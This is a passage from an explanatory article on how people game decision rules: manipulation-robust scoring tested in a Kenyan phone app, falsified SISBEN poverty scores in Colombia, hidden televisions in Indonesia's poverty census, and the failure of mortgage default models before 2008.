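Refitting to all past rounds together works much better. When the simulation does this, the loss falls to about 10 by the second retraining and eventually settles at 7.2, close to the robust rule's 6.9. But by then the company has already used two rules with losses in the thousands. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a bad round does. A website can recover from a week of poor recommendations more easily than a lender can from a portfolio of bad loans.

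The robust rule avoids these rounds by allowing for the response in advance. Its lower constant cancels the average gain from gaming, and its small weights limit how much that gain differs between people. It would look poor in an ordinary test, with a training loss of 7.27 against 0.25, and even in use it is not very accurate. We calculate that paying everybody the same amount would give a loss of about 10, so the robust rule improves on ignoring the signals by only about 30 per cent. The researchers chose these costs to show a case where gaming does great damage, and in that case any linear rule loses most of the information in the signals.

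A designer also has to know the costs, though in one simulation a rough idea of them was enough to prevent the worst outcome. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, simulated a designer who believed that costs were twice their true size and ignored the links between signals. The resulting robust rule had a loss of 10.8, compared with 1.9 for one with the correct costs and 3,961 for ordinary least squares.

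Ordinary refitting can undo a robust rule. A standard refit assumes that people will keep behaving as they do in the latest data, however much the weights change. If those data were collected under a robust rule, the refit may restore larger weights on a signal that people had stopped manipulating only because doing so paid so little.

### Paying for one signal at a time

To measure manipulation costs for real phone users, the researchers paid them to change one signal at a time. Each week, the app randomly assigned each participant either a flat payment or a reward for a single signal. For example, one reward was 12 shillings for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings, and another was 3 shillings for every text sent in the evening, up to 1,000. The researchers also drew the size of the reward at random from six levels for each signal. Two levels were negative, so some people lost money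 for each extra unit.

The flat-payment weeks showed how people naturally used their phones. The size of each person's reward was set at random, so the researchers could attribute average differences in behaviour to the reward. In the model, the shift in a signal is b ÷ c, so if one extra cent per unit moves the signal by two units, c is one half.

A reward of one cent per text led people to send about 24.5 more texts a week, with a standard error of 16.1. A reward of one cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5, with a standard error of 0.28. Björkegren and colleagues therefore describe texts as 49 times more responsive. That ratio is very uncertain because neither estimate is clearly different from zero. Taken together, though, the tests are strong evidence that people changed the signals they were paid for (p < 0.001).

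Rewarding one signal sometimes changed others. People who earned money for missed incoming calls sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. Most estimates of these side effects were too imprecise to use, so the researchers set the effects to zero and gave each signal a separate cost. The general model allows for such links, but the rules tested in the experiment did not use them.

The estimated cost of moving a signal, in cents per unit squared, was 0.03 for texts sent, 0.48 for calls made and 1.11 for calls received, which fits the fact that texts were cheap and that receiving a call requires someone else to make it. People who said they had advanced technical skills found it about 9 per cent easier to move signals. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th percentile, and most of that difference was unrelated to the skills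 people reported.

The researchers checked the quadratic cost assumption by comparing responses to rewards of different sizes. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the reward, as the formula predicts, although people responded less to penalties. Signals that were easier to move on average also varied more from person to person. This is a second reason to reduce their weights, since differences between people are what make payments inaccurate.

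Running such an experiment takes months, so the researchers tested whether a survey could replace it. They asked 171 people, mostly online workers in the United States, to guess how Kenyans would respond to various rewards. The guesses had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured costs. For income, a robust rule built on the guesses achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that the researchers' model predicted with measured costs. For scores on a reasoning test, the guesses gave no improvement.

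### Secret and disclosed rules in use

In the last stage, the app offered rewards for resembling a particular type of person. The targets included income, score on the reasoning test, marital status, technical skill and number of friends. For each target, the researchers fitted a standard rule with LASSO, a form of least squares that penalises large weights and drops weak signals altogether. They also fitted a robust rule, and limited both to three signals so that participants could read them on a small screen. The rules for income, in cents, were:

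standard = 301 − 0.395 × texts sent + 0.065 × texts received + 0.625 × calls made

robust = 305 − 0.107 × texts sent − 0.121 × evening texts + 0.542 × calls made

The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls and much less on texts sent, which are far easier to change. Dividing each weight by the measured difficulty of changing that behavior gives the expected response. By our arithmetic, someone with ordinary gaming ability would send about 11 fewer texts a week under the standard rule and about 3 fewer under the robust one. They would make only about one extra call under either rule.

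Each week, participants received either the standard or the robust rule at random, and the rule was either secret or disclosed. If the rule was secret, they knew only that the app would pay them if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners. The app also showed them the formula in plain language if the rule was disclosed, along with a calculator with sliders for trying out different numbers of calls and texts.

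People were poor at guessing the secret rules. Across all targets, about 61 per cent of the average changes in behaviour under those rules were towards a lower payment. When people could see the formula, about 75 per cent were towards a higher one. Most of the individual changes were too small or variable to distinguish from chance. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) cite these noisy responses in arguing against models that assume everyone responds perfectly to a rule, and point out that stable solutions in the standard model can depend on this assumption.

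The researchers measured accuracy by comparing what each person received with what they should have received. They squared the differences, averaged them and took the square root, which gives an error in dollars. The table shows the results, with standard errors in brackets. Errors were large even without gaming, given that the average payment under the disclosed standard rules was $3.96.

| Target and conditions | Standard rule | Robust rule |
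|---|---|---|
| All targets, flat-payment weeks | $3.66 (0.02) | $3.73 (0.02) |
| All targets, secret | $3.78 (0.09) | $3.71 (0.06) |
| All targets, disclosed | $4.64 (0.16) | $4.13 (0.10) |
| Income only, secret | $3.55 (0.24) | $3.53 (0.25) |
| Income only, disclosed | $3.68 (0.22) | $3.48 (0.22) |

Disclosing the standard rules raised their error by 23 per cent (standard error 5.9 percentage points). When both were disclosed, the robust rules had an error 11 per cent lower than the standard ones (p = 0.021). Switching from secret standard rules to disclosed robust rules would raise the error by 9.3 per cent (standard error 4.2 points). In this setting, designing the rules with gaming in mind removed more than half of the loss of accuracy caused by disclosure.

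That 9.3 per cent includes the benefit of changing the rule. The robust rules had an error of $3.71 when they were secret, and disclosure raised it by about 11 per cent. The 11 per cent figure is the relevant one for a regulator who wants to know how much disclosure would raise the error for a company that already uses robust rules.

For income alone, the robust rule outperformed the standard rule by $0.19 when both were disclosed, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495). That comparison used only 90 weekly observations for the standard rule and 74 for the robust one. The evidence for the robust method therefore depends on the pooled results, which combine more than 1,200 weekly observations for each type of disclosed rule.

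The pooled figures may overstate the effect for a typical target, because Björkegren and colleagues chose targets partly on whether the standard and robust rules for them differed enough to compare. They acknowledge that this favours targets whose rules are sensitive to gaming. They had not listed this criterion in the plan they registered before the experiment.

Some participants had already earned money for changing one of the signals in a rule, which might have taught them how to game it. When the researchers excluded these people as a further check, the disclosed robust rules still had a lower error than the disclosed standard ones ($4.11 against $4.68). But the standard rules' error when secret was now $5.12, with a standard error of 0.45, so disclosure no longer appeared to make them worse. The advantage of robust rules under disclosure is therefore better supported than the exact size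 of the loss from disclosure. The estimate of that loss also changed between drafts, from 23 per cent in the 2020 version to 17 per cent in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023).

Phone use also predicted the target characteristics poorly, even before any gaming. It explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income or reasoning scores (an R-squared near 0.03). Björkegren and colleagues suggest that this was because their participants were fairly similar and were observed only briefly. Predictions this weak reduce the typical error by about 1.5 per cent compared with paying everyone the average, so for income, even a small amount of gaming could make a rule less accurate than a flat payment.

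This makes it hard to apply the percentages to a real lender. A lender with more informative signals would gain more accuracy from them, but would probably also give them larger weights. Gaming could then be much worse, because the undeserved part of a payment grows with the square of the weight. The average weekly payment in the experiment was similar to a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, but real borrowers can share what they learn over several years.

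The model greatly overestimated the harm from disclosing the standard rules, predicting an error of about $7.80 when the actual error was $4.64. For the robust rules, it predicted about $4.02, and the actual error was $4.13. The researchers conclude that the method works by avoiding weights that could invite heavy gaming, without having to predict exactly how bad that gaming would be. Their results fit this explanation, as does the simulation in which a designer who assumed the wrong costs still avoided disaster.

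The model's forecasts for other standard rules need caution, because participants in Nairobi responded much less strongly to standard rules than the model predicted. For example, the researchers used the measured costs to simulate repeated retraining of the Kenyan rules, with people responding fully to every new rule. Accuracy came close to that of the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse again. For reasoning scores, the retrained rule eventually did worse than the original rule.

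### Simple rules with complicated signals

The experiment does not show whether simple rules are easier to game than flexible ones, because both the standard and the robust rules were simple. Each used at most three signals and a formula that fitted on a phone screen, and a computer learned the weights for both. Their errors differed because of which signals they used and how much weight they gave them. The 2023 version extends the method to decision trees, which sort people through a series of yes-or-no questions, but the researchers tested only linear rules in the field.

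A simple rule can use a signal that takes some work to calculate, and the cost measurements suggest that such signals can be harder to manipulate. How much a person's number of texts varies from one weekday to another had an estimated manipulation cost of 28, compared with 0.03 for the number of texts. According to the 2020 version, average call length was harder to change than the number of calls, and variation in call length was harder still.

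Part of this difference is arithmetic, since someone who makes 50 calls a week has to add 50 seconds of talking to raise their average call length by one second. The largest cost estimates, which run into the billions, are also imprecise. They mainly mean that rewards had little detectable effect, because the estimation method pushes weak responses towards zero. People may also have failed to change some signals because they did not know how. If so, those signals could become easier to game with practice.

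Björkegren and colleagues also used their model to test the standard method when it could choose only from the half of the signals that were hardest to manipulate. For income, the predicted error under disclosure fell from $3.88 to $3.60, almost as low as the robust rule's $3.59. For reasoning scores, it stayed at $4.99, compared with $4.98 for the robust rule, because the restriction removed useful signals as well as easily manipulated ones. A designer who knows which signals are easy to manipulate may therefore get most of the robust rule's benefit by dropping them, at least for some targets.

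Disclosing the rule makes it harder to choose signals. When the researchers looked for alternatives to easily gamed signals, they excluded measures of variation from part of the search because participants would have found them hard to understand. Focus groups had struggled with decimals, so the app showed a weight of 0.3 shillings per text as 3 shillings for every 10 texts.

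## Poverty scores for welfare: Colombia and Indonesia

Governments in many poorer countries decide who gets welfare by scoring households on their housing and possessions. Most people there work informally or on farms and pay no income tax, so officials have no record of what they earn. To reach people in poverty, officials instead use a *proxy means test*, which predicts how poor a household is. Interviewers go door to door and ask about such things as the roof, the floor, schooling and whether the family owns a refrigerator. A formula weights the answers into a score, which serves as the proxy for poverty, and households on the poor side of a cut-off qualify.

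Households can see which questions the interviewer asks, but governments almost always keep the weights secret, according to Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*. Colombia was an exception in the late 1990s, when local officials learned the exact formula.

### Scoring a family in Colombia

Colombia's system is called SISBEN, a Spanish abbreviation of "system for selecting beneficiaries". Between 1994 and 2003, municipalities interviewed nearly 26 million people for its first version. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) analysed the records of about 18 million of them, who lived in poorer and middling urban neighbourhoods.

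The score added up points for 14 items and ranged from 0, for the poorest, to 100. According to a policy note from Universidad de los Andes, the designers sorted the items into four groups and weighted them by principal component analysis, a method for combining variables that tend to rise and fall together. An urban family with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance, the largest benefit. The table applies the official points to a hypothetical family.

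| Group | Recorded answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Education and work | Main earner has some secondary school and is self-employed without social security; household averages 5 to 10 years of schooling | 9.97 |
| Housing | Brick walls, zinc roof without a ceiling, cement floor, one to three basic appliances | 17.35 |
| Family and income | Some children, about half the family in work, one room for every two people, income per person 35 to 50 per cent of the minimum wage | 7.00 |
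| Utilities | Piped water, toilet connected to a sewer, rubbish collection | 17.36 |
| Total | | 51.68 |

This family doesn't qualify. Recording a latrine in place of its toilet would lower its score by 4.38 points to 47.30, just above the cut-off. Recording no appliances and an income below 15 per cent of the minimum wage would lower the score by 5.68 points to 46.00, which is low enough to qualify. Someone who has the table of points can find a combination that works in a minute instead of having to guess.

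The central government wrote the questionnaire and the software that calculated the scores. Municipalities carried out the interviews, chose when to hold them and processed the answers.

### The drop at 47

In the early years, many Colombians believed that an interview was enough to get benefits. Camacho and Conover found that municipalities conducted unusually many interviews around mayoral elections, especially in 1997. They call this timing strategic but not necessarily corrupt.

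Some time after July 1997, the National Planning Department (DNP) explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 on, far more people scored just below 47 than just above it. Camacho and Conover measured how much the percentage of people at each score fell at the cut-off. From 1994 to 1997 the drop was never more than 0.08 percentage points and could have been chance. It was 0.87 points in 1998, peaked at 1.68 in 2001 and was still 1.55 in 2003. These later drops are large, because there are about a hundred possible scores and the average score has only about 1 per cent of the people.

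A *density test* checks whether a drop like this could be random. The analyst counts the cases at each score, fits one line to the counts just below the cut-off and another to those just above, and extends both to the cut-off. If nobody can control a score precisely, the lines should meet there apart from random variation. The test divides the gap between them by its standard error. If we expect 10,000 families at each of two neighbouring scores, chance alone will typically make the counts differ by about 140. A difference of 3,000 would be practically impossible by chance.

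Several innocent explanations besides chance fail to account for the drop at 47. The points might add up to 46 or 47 more often than to 48, but Camacho and Conover counted the ways of reaching each score, about 16 billion combinations in all, and found no jump at the cut-off. They also applied the formula to answers from national household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003, which did not decide anyone's benefits, and those scores show no drop at 47 in any year. A recession in 1999 might have made more people poor, or municipalities might have turned to poorer neighbourhoods, but either change would shift the whole distribution to the left without producing a sharp edge at 47.

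The surveys also suggest that people got below the line mostly through false information in the SISBEN records, rather than by changing how they lived. If families had sold their appliances or put off home improvements to qualify, their survey answers would have shown the same concentration below 47, but they did not.

### Who changed the answers

A density test can't identify who manipulated the scores, but the records contain traces of manipulation on a scale that only officials could have managed. Households also had opportunities, and Camacho and Conover mention stories of families hiding possessions and even borrowing children. Interviewers could have sold favourable answers.

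When the researchers recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched, so in most places the answers must have been false and nobody had just typed in a lower total. In one municipality, officials recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. The people lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31 and identical answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. The same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker had handled all the interviews.

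The researchers then looked for towns and months in which an unusually high share of families had the same points in all four groups as another family. This search flagged about 415,000 people. Some may have been real neighbours with similar lives, but 97 per cent of those flagged scored below 47, compared with about half of people in the 1993 national survey. Municipalities had interviewed 91 per cent of them after 1997.

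The density test can also miss such copying. The 45,000 people with a score of 31 were 16 points below the cut-off of 47, so they did not add to the drop there.

Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that about three million people, in a country of about 40 million, had their scores falsely lowered. That is about a third of the number who should have qualified according to the surveys, and it cost about 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. Some families just above the line were surely in need, since people with a score of 47 had incomes of only about $49 a month per person, adjusted for local prices. Camacho and Conover accept that manipulation might have helped if it reached such families, but think it was probably wasteful if political connections decided who benefited.

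Mayors had a motive to lower scores, since a family that gained health insurance might vote for the mayor's party. They could not serve two terms in a row, but they could help a chosen successor or run for another post. Camacho and Conover compared the winning margin in one mayoral election with the excess of scores just below 47 in the six months before the next. When the margin was about 18 percentage points narrower, the excess was 0.18 standard deviations larger. They found no clear relationship in the six months before that period or in the same months a year earlier, which suggests the election was the cause.

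This evidence is weaker than the evidence of manipulation. The main estimate uses only 132 observations, and by our calculation the estimate for a year earlier, 0.07, is too imprecise to distinguish clearly from it. Local scrutiny seems to have helped only slightly. Camacho and Conover report in the appendix to the published article that towns with more community organisations or newspaper readers had a smaller excess, but only by a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

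### Three more versions of the formula

Colombia introduced its next formula, SISBEN II, in 2005. The government wrote a new questionnaire and, as Camacho and Conover report, kept the weights secret. It also restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. But one of the new signals was the official rank of a family's neighbourhood, and people soon began asking local offices to record a lower rank. The offices made the changes without checking them, according to *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016), a paper from CONPES, the government's council for economic and social policy.

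SISBEN III, in use from 2011, dropped the neighbourhood rank. It had 27 variables, but eight of them carried half the weight. Municipal offices could calculate a preliminary score before the DNP published the official one, so staff and citizens could learn which answers lowered a score without seeing the formula. CONPES describes a family whose score fell from 12 to 5.1 after it reported moving from a house to a single room, when nothing else had changed. One type of dwelling accounted for 24 to 43 per cent of households in SISBEN, depending on the area, but at most 7 per cent in other data sources.

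Up to the end of 2015, the number of people with scores below 30, low enough for almost every national programme, grew by 13 per cent a year. The whole database grew by only 4.4 per cent a year, and poverty in the country was falling. Some of the growth in low scores may have had causes other than false answers. About three-quarters of the people in the database still had records from 2009 to 2011, partly because families whose lives had improved were afraid to report the change.

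The formula had also become outdated. CONPES applied it to answers from a national survey and found that the exclusion error for income poverty (poor people the formula misses) rose from 19.8 to 28.5 per cent by 2015. False answers in the SISBEN database can't explain that increase, because the calculation did not use them. The weights came from the 2005 census, and SISBEN III did not count income.

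SISBEN IV took over in 2021 and is closer to a learned rule with many inputs. It replaces the published score with four groups, from A (extreme poverty) to D (not poor), based on a household's capacity to earn income (Alcaldía de Cúcuta, 2025). In *Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios de Programas Sociales*, a presentation for the DNP, Pabón (2022) says that the model has too many variables for a few to dominate. Machine-learning methods reduced errors of inclusion and exclusion by more than 20 points. Interviewers now enter answers on mobile devices, and the DNP compares them with other government records. Pabón lists these safeguards but does not mention secrecy.

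The lower error rates measure how well the model identifies poor households, but do not show whether people are gaming it. Faster updates help keep records current, but they may also make gaming easier because people learn sooner which answers matter. Families can request a new interview online, and the DNP aims to publish results within six days of receiving them from the municipality. DNP data from 2024 cover about 12.4 million households, with 58 per cent of them in groups A and B. The four groups were still in use in 2026, according to El Cronista's *Cómo actualizar el Sisbén en 2026*, although each welfare programme decides for itself whom to pay.

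### Hidden televisions in Indonesia

A household can lower its score by giving a false answer or by changing what it owns. A household that hides its television under a cloth still has it, and a more careful inspector might find it. But if a household doesn't buy a television in order to keep its score low, its answer is true, so no inspection can correct the score, and the household goes without something it wanted. Similarly, when England and Scotland taxed windows in the 18th and 19th centuries, people boarded up their windows and had less daylight.

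Banerjee and colleagues tested for both responses in a nationwide experiment. In 2015, Indonesia's government interviewed 25 million households for its poverty census, which covered 34 kinds of assets and housing features. The researchers randomly varied the questionnaire across the country's 34 provinces. In half of them, interviewers asked whether the household owned a flat-screen television, and in the other half they asked how many rooms the home had. A separate random draw decided whether they asked about mobile-phone SIM cards or a modern toilet. Officials had held meetings in every village and urban neighbourhood to explain that the census would help decide who received benefits, but they did not reveal the formula.

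About six months later, a separate national survey asked nearly 300,000 households about all four items. About 11 per cent said they owned a flat-screen television. In provinces where the census had asked about televisions, reported ownership was 1.7 percentage points lower than elsewhere, or about 15 per cent lower (p = 0.003). The other three questions had no detectable effect. A year later the difference had shrunk to 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

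People apparently carried their caution over to this survey, even though it had no role in deciding benefits. This is a problem for studies, like the Colombian ones, that use survey answers as an independent check on a welfare score.

To find out whether people had really bought fewer televisions, the researchers obtained monthly sales figures from a market research firm whose data covered 85 to 90 per cent of the market. If the reported fall were real, sales in the affected provinces would have dropped by 61 per cent over those six months. Sales did not drop at all, and the researchers could rule out a fall of more than about 4 per cent. They conclude that at least 96 per cent of the decline came from changes in what people reported. Phone companies' records showed no clear fall in SIM cards either, but these estimates were much less precise.

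The sales evidence is imprecise because the firm supplied only totals for four groups of provinces. In two of the three analyses, asking about SIM cards appeared to raise television sales by about 20 per cent, probably because the groups differed in unrelated ways. Even so, a 61 per cent fall in television sales would be hard to miss in these data.

People may have hidden televisions and not the other items because they thought it would help them more. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that, if the formula had counted televisions, denying ownership would have raised many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. Interviewers can also see rooms and toilets for themselves, which makes lying about them harder. This fits the Kenyan finding that people respond more when a signal is easy to change, but Banerjee and colleagues call their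 explanation speculative.

The experiment could not show any effect on who received benefits, because the government left all four new questions out of its final formula. It also did not measure how often people lied in the census itself, since people in each province answered only that province's version of the questions.

### Why the two cases differ

Officials in Colombia knew every weight and the exact cut-off, so they could give a family a score just below it. In Indonesia, only a few staff in Jakarta knew the formula. A household could guess that a television would count against it, but could not tell whether hiding one would be enough to qualify. SISBEN III falls between these two cases because its preliminary scores let people learn by trial and error.

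The people who entered the data also had different incentives. In Colombia, municipalities entered it under mayors who wanted votes, and one office could alter thousands of records. In Indonesia, the national statistics agency collected the data and other agencies chose the beneficiaries, so interviewers had less to gain from falsifying answers. Indonesia had the advantages of both secrecy and this separation of jobs, so comparing the two countries can't show which mattered more.

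The studies also measured different things. Camacho and Conover examined the records that decided who got benefits, while Banerjee and colleagues examined a later survey and shop sales. Indonesians' unchanged purchases are good evidence that the test did not distort what people bought, but not that they answered the census honestly. Where the studies overlap, both indicate that false reporting was a bigger problem than changed behaviour.

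Banerjee and colleagues suggest that governments may favour complicated, secret formulas because simple rules distort behaviour more. They mention the charity GiveDirectly, which at first chose recipients by whether they had a thatched roof. Their experiment did not include a simple rule for comparison, so their explanation is still a conjecture. Experience with SISBEN I suggests that adding signals is not enough to prevent manipulation. A family would find it hard to fake all 14 items in front of an interviewer, but a data-entry worker could change any of them with a few keystrokes.

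## Mortgage lending by credit score and loan-to-value ratio

In Colombia, false answers made the poverty score unreliable. A proxy can also fail when every recorded figure is true, if people used to combine it with unrecorded information. This seems to have happened in American mortgage lending in the years before the 2008 financial crisis.

American lenders summarise a mortgage largely in two numbers. The *credit score*, usually from the company FICO, ranks people by their risk of missing payments over the next two years. Nearly all scores lie between 500 and 800, and a higher score means lower risk. The score reflects debts and past repayments but leaves out income and assets. The *loan-to-value ratio* is the loan as a percentage of the home's value, so someone who borrows $90,000 to buy a $100,000 home has a ratio of 90.

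A loan officer who interviews the applicant may also learn, for example, that the applicant's employer is cutting jobs or that an appraiser has inflated the home's value. Economists call this *soft information* because the lender cannot easily prove it to an outsider.

A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has a reason to investigate the borrower. But lenders increasingly sold their loans through securitisation, which turns pools of loans into securities for investors. In subprime lending, which serves people with weak credit records, the securitised share rose from about 30 per cent in 1997 to almost 85 per cent in 2006. According to *Mortgage Financing in the Housing Boom and Bust* (Keys, Piskorski and colleagues, 2013), investors came to accept the credit score and loan-to-value ratio as sufficient for predicting default. The share of new subprime loans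 with incomplete proof of income and assets rose from under 20 per cent before 2000 to about half in 2006. The average time a lender took to sell a loan fell from over 16 months in 2000 to five months in 2006.

### Two borrowers with the same numbers

Suppose a nurse with a secure job and a builder whose firm is about to close each apply to borrow $100,000. Both have a credit score of 620 and a loan-to-value ratio of 90. Each would owe $115,000 after a year, and the lender would recover $60,000 if either defaulted. The nurse has a 5 per cent chance of defaulting and the builder a 40 per cent chance. On average, the nurse's loan brings in $112,250, a gain of $12,250, while the builder's brings in $93,000, a loss of $7,000. A loan officer can find out which applicant is the safer borrower at a cost of $1,000 per applicant.

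A lender that keeps its loans should pay for the checks, since they cost $2,000 and prevent a loss of $7,000.

If the lender sells every loan, buyers see two identical applications and pay the same price for both. Buyers who trusted the lender to turn the builder away would pay up to $112,250 per loan, and the lender could then make $12,250 by lending to the builder and selling the loan. Buyers who expect this will pay only the average value, $102,625. At that price the lender still gains $2,625 on each loan, including the builder's. Checking would cost the lender $2,000, and if it then turned the builder away, it would lose the profit from selling that loan.

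*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) proves a more general version of this result. In its model, the lender sells each loan with a fixed probability and cannot choose which ones it keeps. It gathers soft information if that probability is low enough and does not if it is high enough. With our figures, buyers can rely on the lender to gather this information only if it sells at most about 26 per cent of its loans. If it sells more than about 52 per cent, it will not gather the information even when buyers pay only the average price.

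A statistical model fitted to loans from the earlier period would predict a default rate of 5 per cent for applicants with these two numbers, because only people like the nurse got loans then. Once people like the builder get loans too, the rate is 22.5 per cent. Neither applicant has changed, and both numbers are as accurate as before. The numbers had predicted default well only because loan officers were rejecting the riskiest applicants among those with the same numbers. The lender's unrewarded effort falls to its minimum, as the omitted attributes do in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

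### A default model that stopped working

To test this account, Rajan and colleagues examined about 2.9 million securitised subprime loans made for home purchases between 1997 and 2006. Credit score and loan-to-value ratio together accounted for 3 per cent of the variation in interest rates in 1997, 14 per cent in 2000, 32 per cent in 2003 and 50 per cent in 2006. Interest rates also converged among borrowers with the same credit score, and did so fastest at low scores, where soft information should matter most.

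If credit scores had become more accurate, lenders would have had good reason to rely on them, but default predictions should not have got worse. Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, using the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, type of loan and level of documentation. They then used it to predict how many later loans would default within two years. We calculated the predicted rates in the table by subtracting the model's average errors from the actual rates.

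| Year of loan | Predicted defaults (%) | Actual defaults (%) | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0 | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9 | 11.9 | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1 | 13.9 | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7 | 33.2 | 25.5 |

The model estimated that the 2006 loans were safer than the 2001 loans. The average credit score had risen from 611 to 636, but the default rate doubled.

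The errors were largest for people with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios. For 2006 loans, we calculate from the published coefficients that a score 70 points lower went with an error about 8 percentage points larger. When the researchers refitted the model each year to all earlier loans, it underpredicted 2006 defaults by 20.1 percentage points for borrowers with incomplete documents and by 9.8 for those with full documents. For 2001 and 2002 loans, there was no clear difference between the two groups.

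House prices began to fall in 2006, which also caused defaults. To account for this, Rajan and colleagues gave the model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known. With yearly refitting, this reduced the error from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans and from 8.3 to 4.9 for 2005 loans. House prices therefore explain a large part of the worst errors, but little of the errors for 2001 to 2004 loans, which the adjustment hardly changed. As a further check, they used the same method to predict defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, before most lenders were selling loans heavily, and the average error was close to zero.

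Borrowers might also have gamed their credit scores. If they had raised their scores just before applying, the scores should have dropped soon afterwards. In a separate set of loans, such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, whereas the default model had failed mainly for those with low scores. Rajan and colleagues add that a careful lender could often detect manipulation from the applicant's credit report, so failing to check would be another case of lost soft information.

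No dataset records what loan officers knew or chose not to find out, so all this evidence is indirect. Other changes that the data omit, such as borrowers taking out second loans, could have produced some of the same errors. Still, the explanation accounts for several patterns together, including the convergence of interest rates at a given score. If lenders had instead accepted riskier borrowers because funding was cheaper, those rates should have spread out. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), the published version of the study, describes the incentive in terms closer to gaming: lenders that sell loans have a reason to make ones that rate well on the characteristics they report to investors.

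A more sophisticated formula would not have solved the problem, because it would have used the same reported facts. More historical data could have made the predictions worse by adding loans from the years when lenders still checked them. In November 2007, after the market had begun to collapse, the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans with no documentation by about 60 per cent.

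### The dispute over 620

In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2008) compared loans to borrowers with credit scores just above and just below 620. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, had warned about borrowers with scores below 620. Keys and colleagues argued that private investors turned this warning into a buying rule, which made a loan at 621 easier to sell than one at 619. Borrowers at these two scores are practically identical, so any difference in how their loans perform should come from how carefully lenders checked them.

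Among loans with incomplete documents, lenders had securitised more than twice as many just above a credit score of 620 as just below. The loans above the line defaulted within two years more often, by about half a percentage point to one point on an average default rate of 5 per cent, although their higher scores should have made them very slightly safer. For fully documented loans, the researchers found a similar cut-off at 600, again with twice as many loans above it, but no significant difference in defaults. That fits the theory, because full documents leave less for a loan officer to discover.

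The cluster of loans above a credit score of 620 resembles the bunching in Colombia, but it came mostly from lenders' decisions about whom to lend to. Credit scores in the general population show no jump at 620.

Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, object that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had addressed the 620 cut-off to lenders, not investors. In a 1995 letter, Freddie Mac told lenders to do a basic review of applicants with credit scores above 660, a comprehensive review of those between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed review of those below 620. Both companies also built the cut-offs into widely used underwriting software, which lenders applied even to loans they kept. An applicant at 619 was therefore more likely to face a manual review than one at 620, regardless of who ended up owning the loan.

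They show why a careful lender might want such a rule. Suppose a manual review costs a fraction c of the loan and detects a future defaulter with probability s, and that a defaulter repays nothing. The review is worth its cost when

chance of default × s > c

If c is 1 per cent and s is one half, the lender should review every applicant with more than a 2 per cent chance of default. For applicants just above that threshold, the review removes half of the future defaulters, so about 1 per cent of the approved loans default. The lender doesn't review applicants just below it, and 2 per cent of them default. The default rate therefore jumps at the threshold even though the lender sells none of its loans.

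The two theories differ on whether the chance of selling a loan also jumps at 620. Keys and colleagues had data only on securitised loans, so a larger number of them above 620 could mean either that lenders sold a larger share of their loans or that they made more loans. Bubb and Kaufman used records that included loans lenders had kept. Among loans from 2003 to 2007 small enough for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate jumped by 3.3 percentage points at 620, from 23.2 per cent just below, while the share sold fell by 0.6 points. For larger loans, the share sold rose at 620 by 2 points from about 81 per cent, but at 660 the default rate jumped by 3.2 points with no significant change in the share sold.

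Bubb and Kaufman also applied their opponents' method to the loans that lenders had kept. At a credit score of 620, the number of these loans jumped by about 40 per cent and their default rate by 6.5 percentage points. By their opponents' reasoning, this would prove that keeping loans makes lenders careless. The cut-off also persisted in 2008 and 2009, when private investors had almost stopped buying mortgages.

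Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) replied in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* with data on both sold and kept loans. They limit the claim to subprime loans with incomplete documents. For these loans, they find that both the share sold and the speed of sale affected how lenders screened. Bubb and Kaufman had already objected to studying those loans alone, because asking for documents is part of screening. They also objected to treating the private market as separate, because 18 per cent of the smaller loans in their 2003 to 2007 data had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times.

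Bubb and Kaufman have the stronger case on the cut-off itself. Lenders were directly instructed to check people with scores below 620 more carefully, so the jump in defaults can't measure the effect of selling loans. This does not show that selling was harmless. In the published version, *Securitization and moral hazard* (2014), Bubb and Kaufman conclude that the cut-offs provide no evidence about that effect.

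The objection doesn't undermine the default-model study, which doesn't rely on the credit score of 620. The study compares years in which lenders sold different shares of their loans, and finds the largest errors where the theory predicts them. The dispute does weaken the idea that lenders must stop checking borrowers once they sell their loans. Large buyers can specify the checks they want, audit files, return bad loans and stop dealing with careless lenders. In the example, if a buyer could inspect the builder's file, the lender would again have a reason to ask about the job.

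### Choosing between credit scores

After the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008, both companies began requiring full documentation, which turned some soft information into hard information. Credit scores remained important, and the main change since then has been which scores the companies accept.

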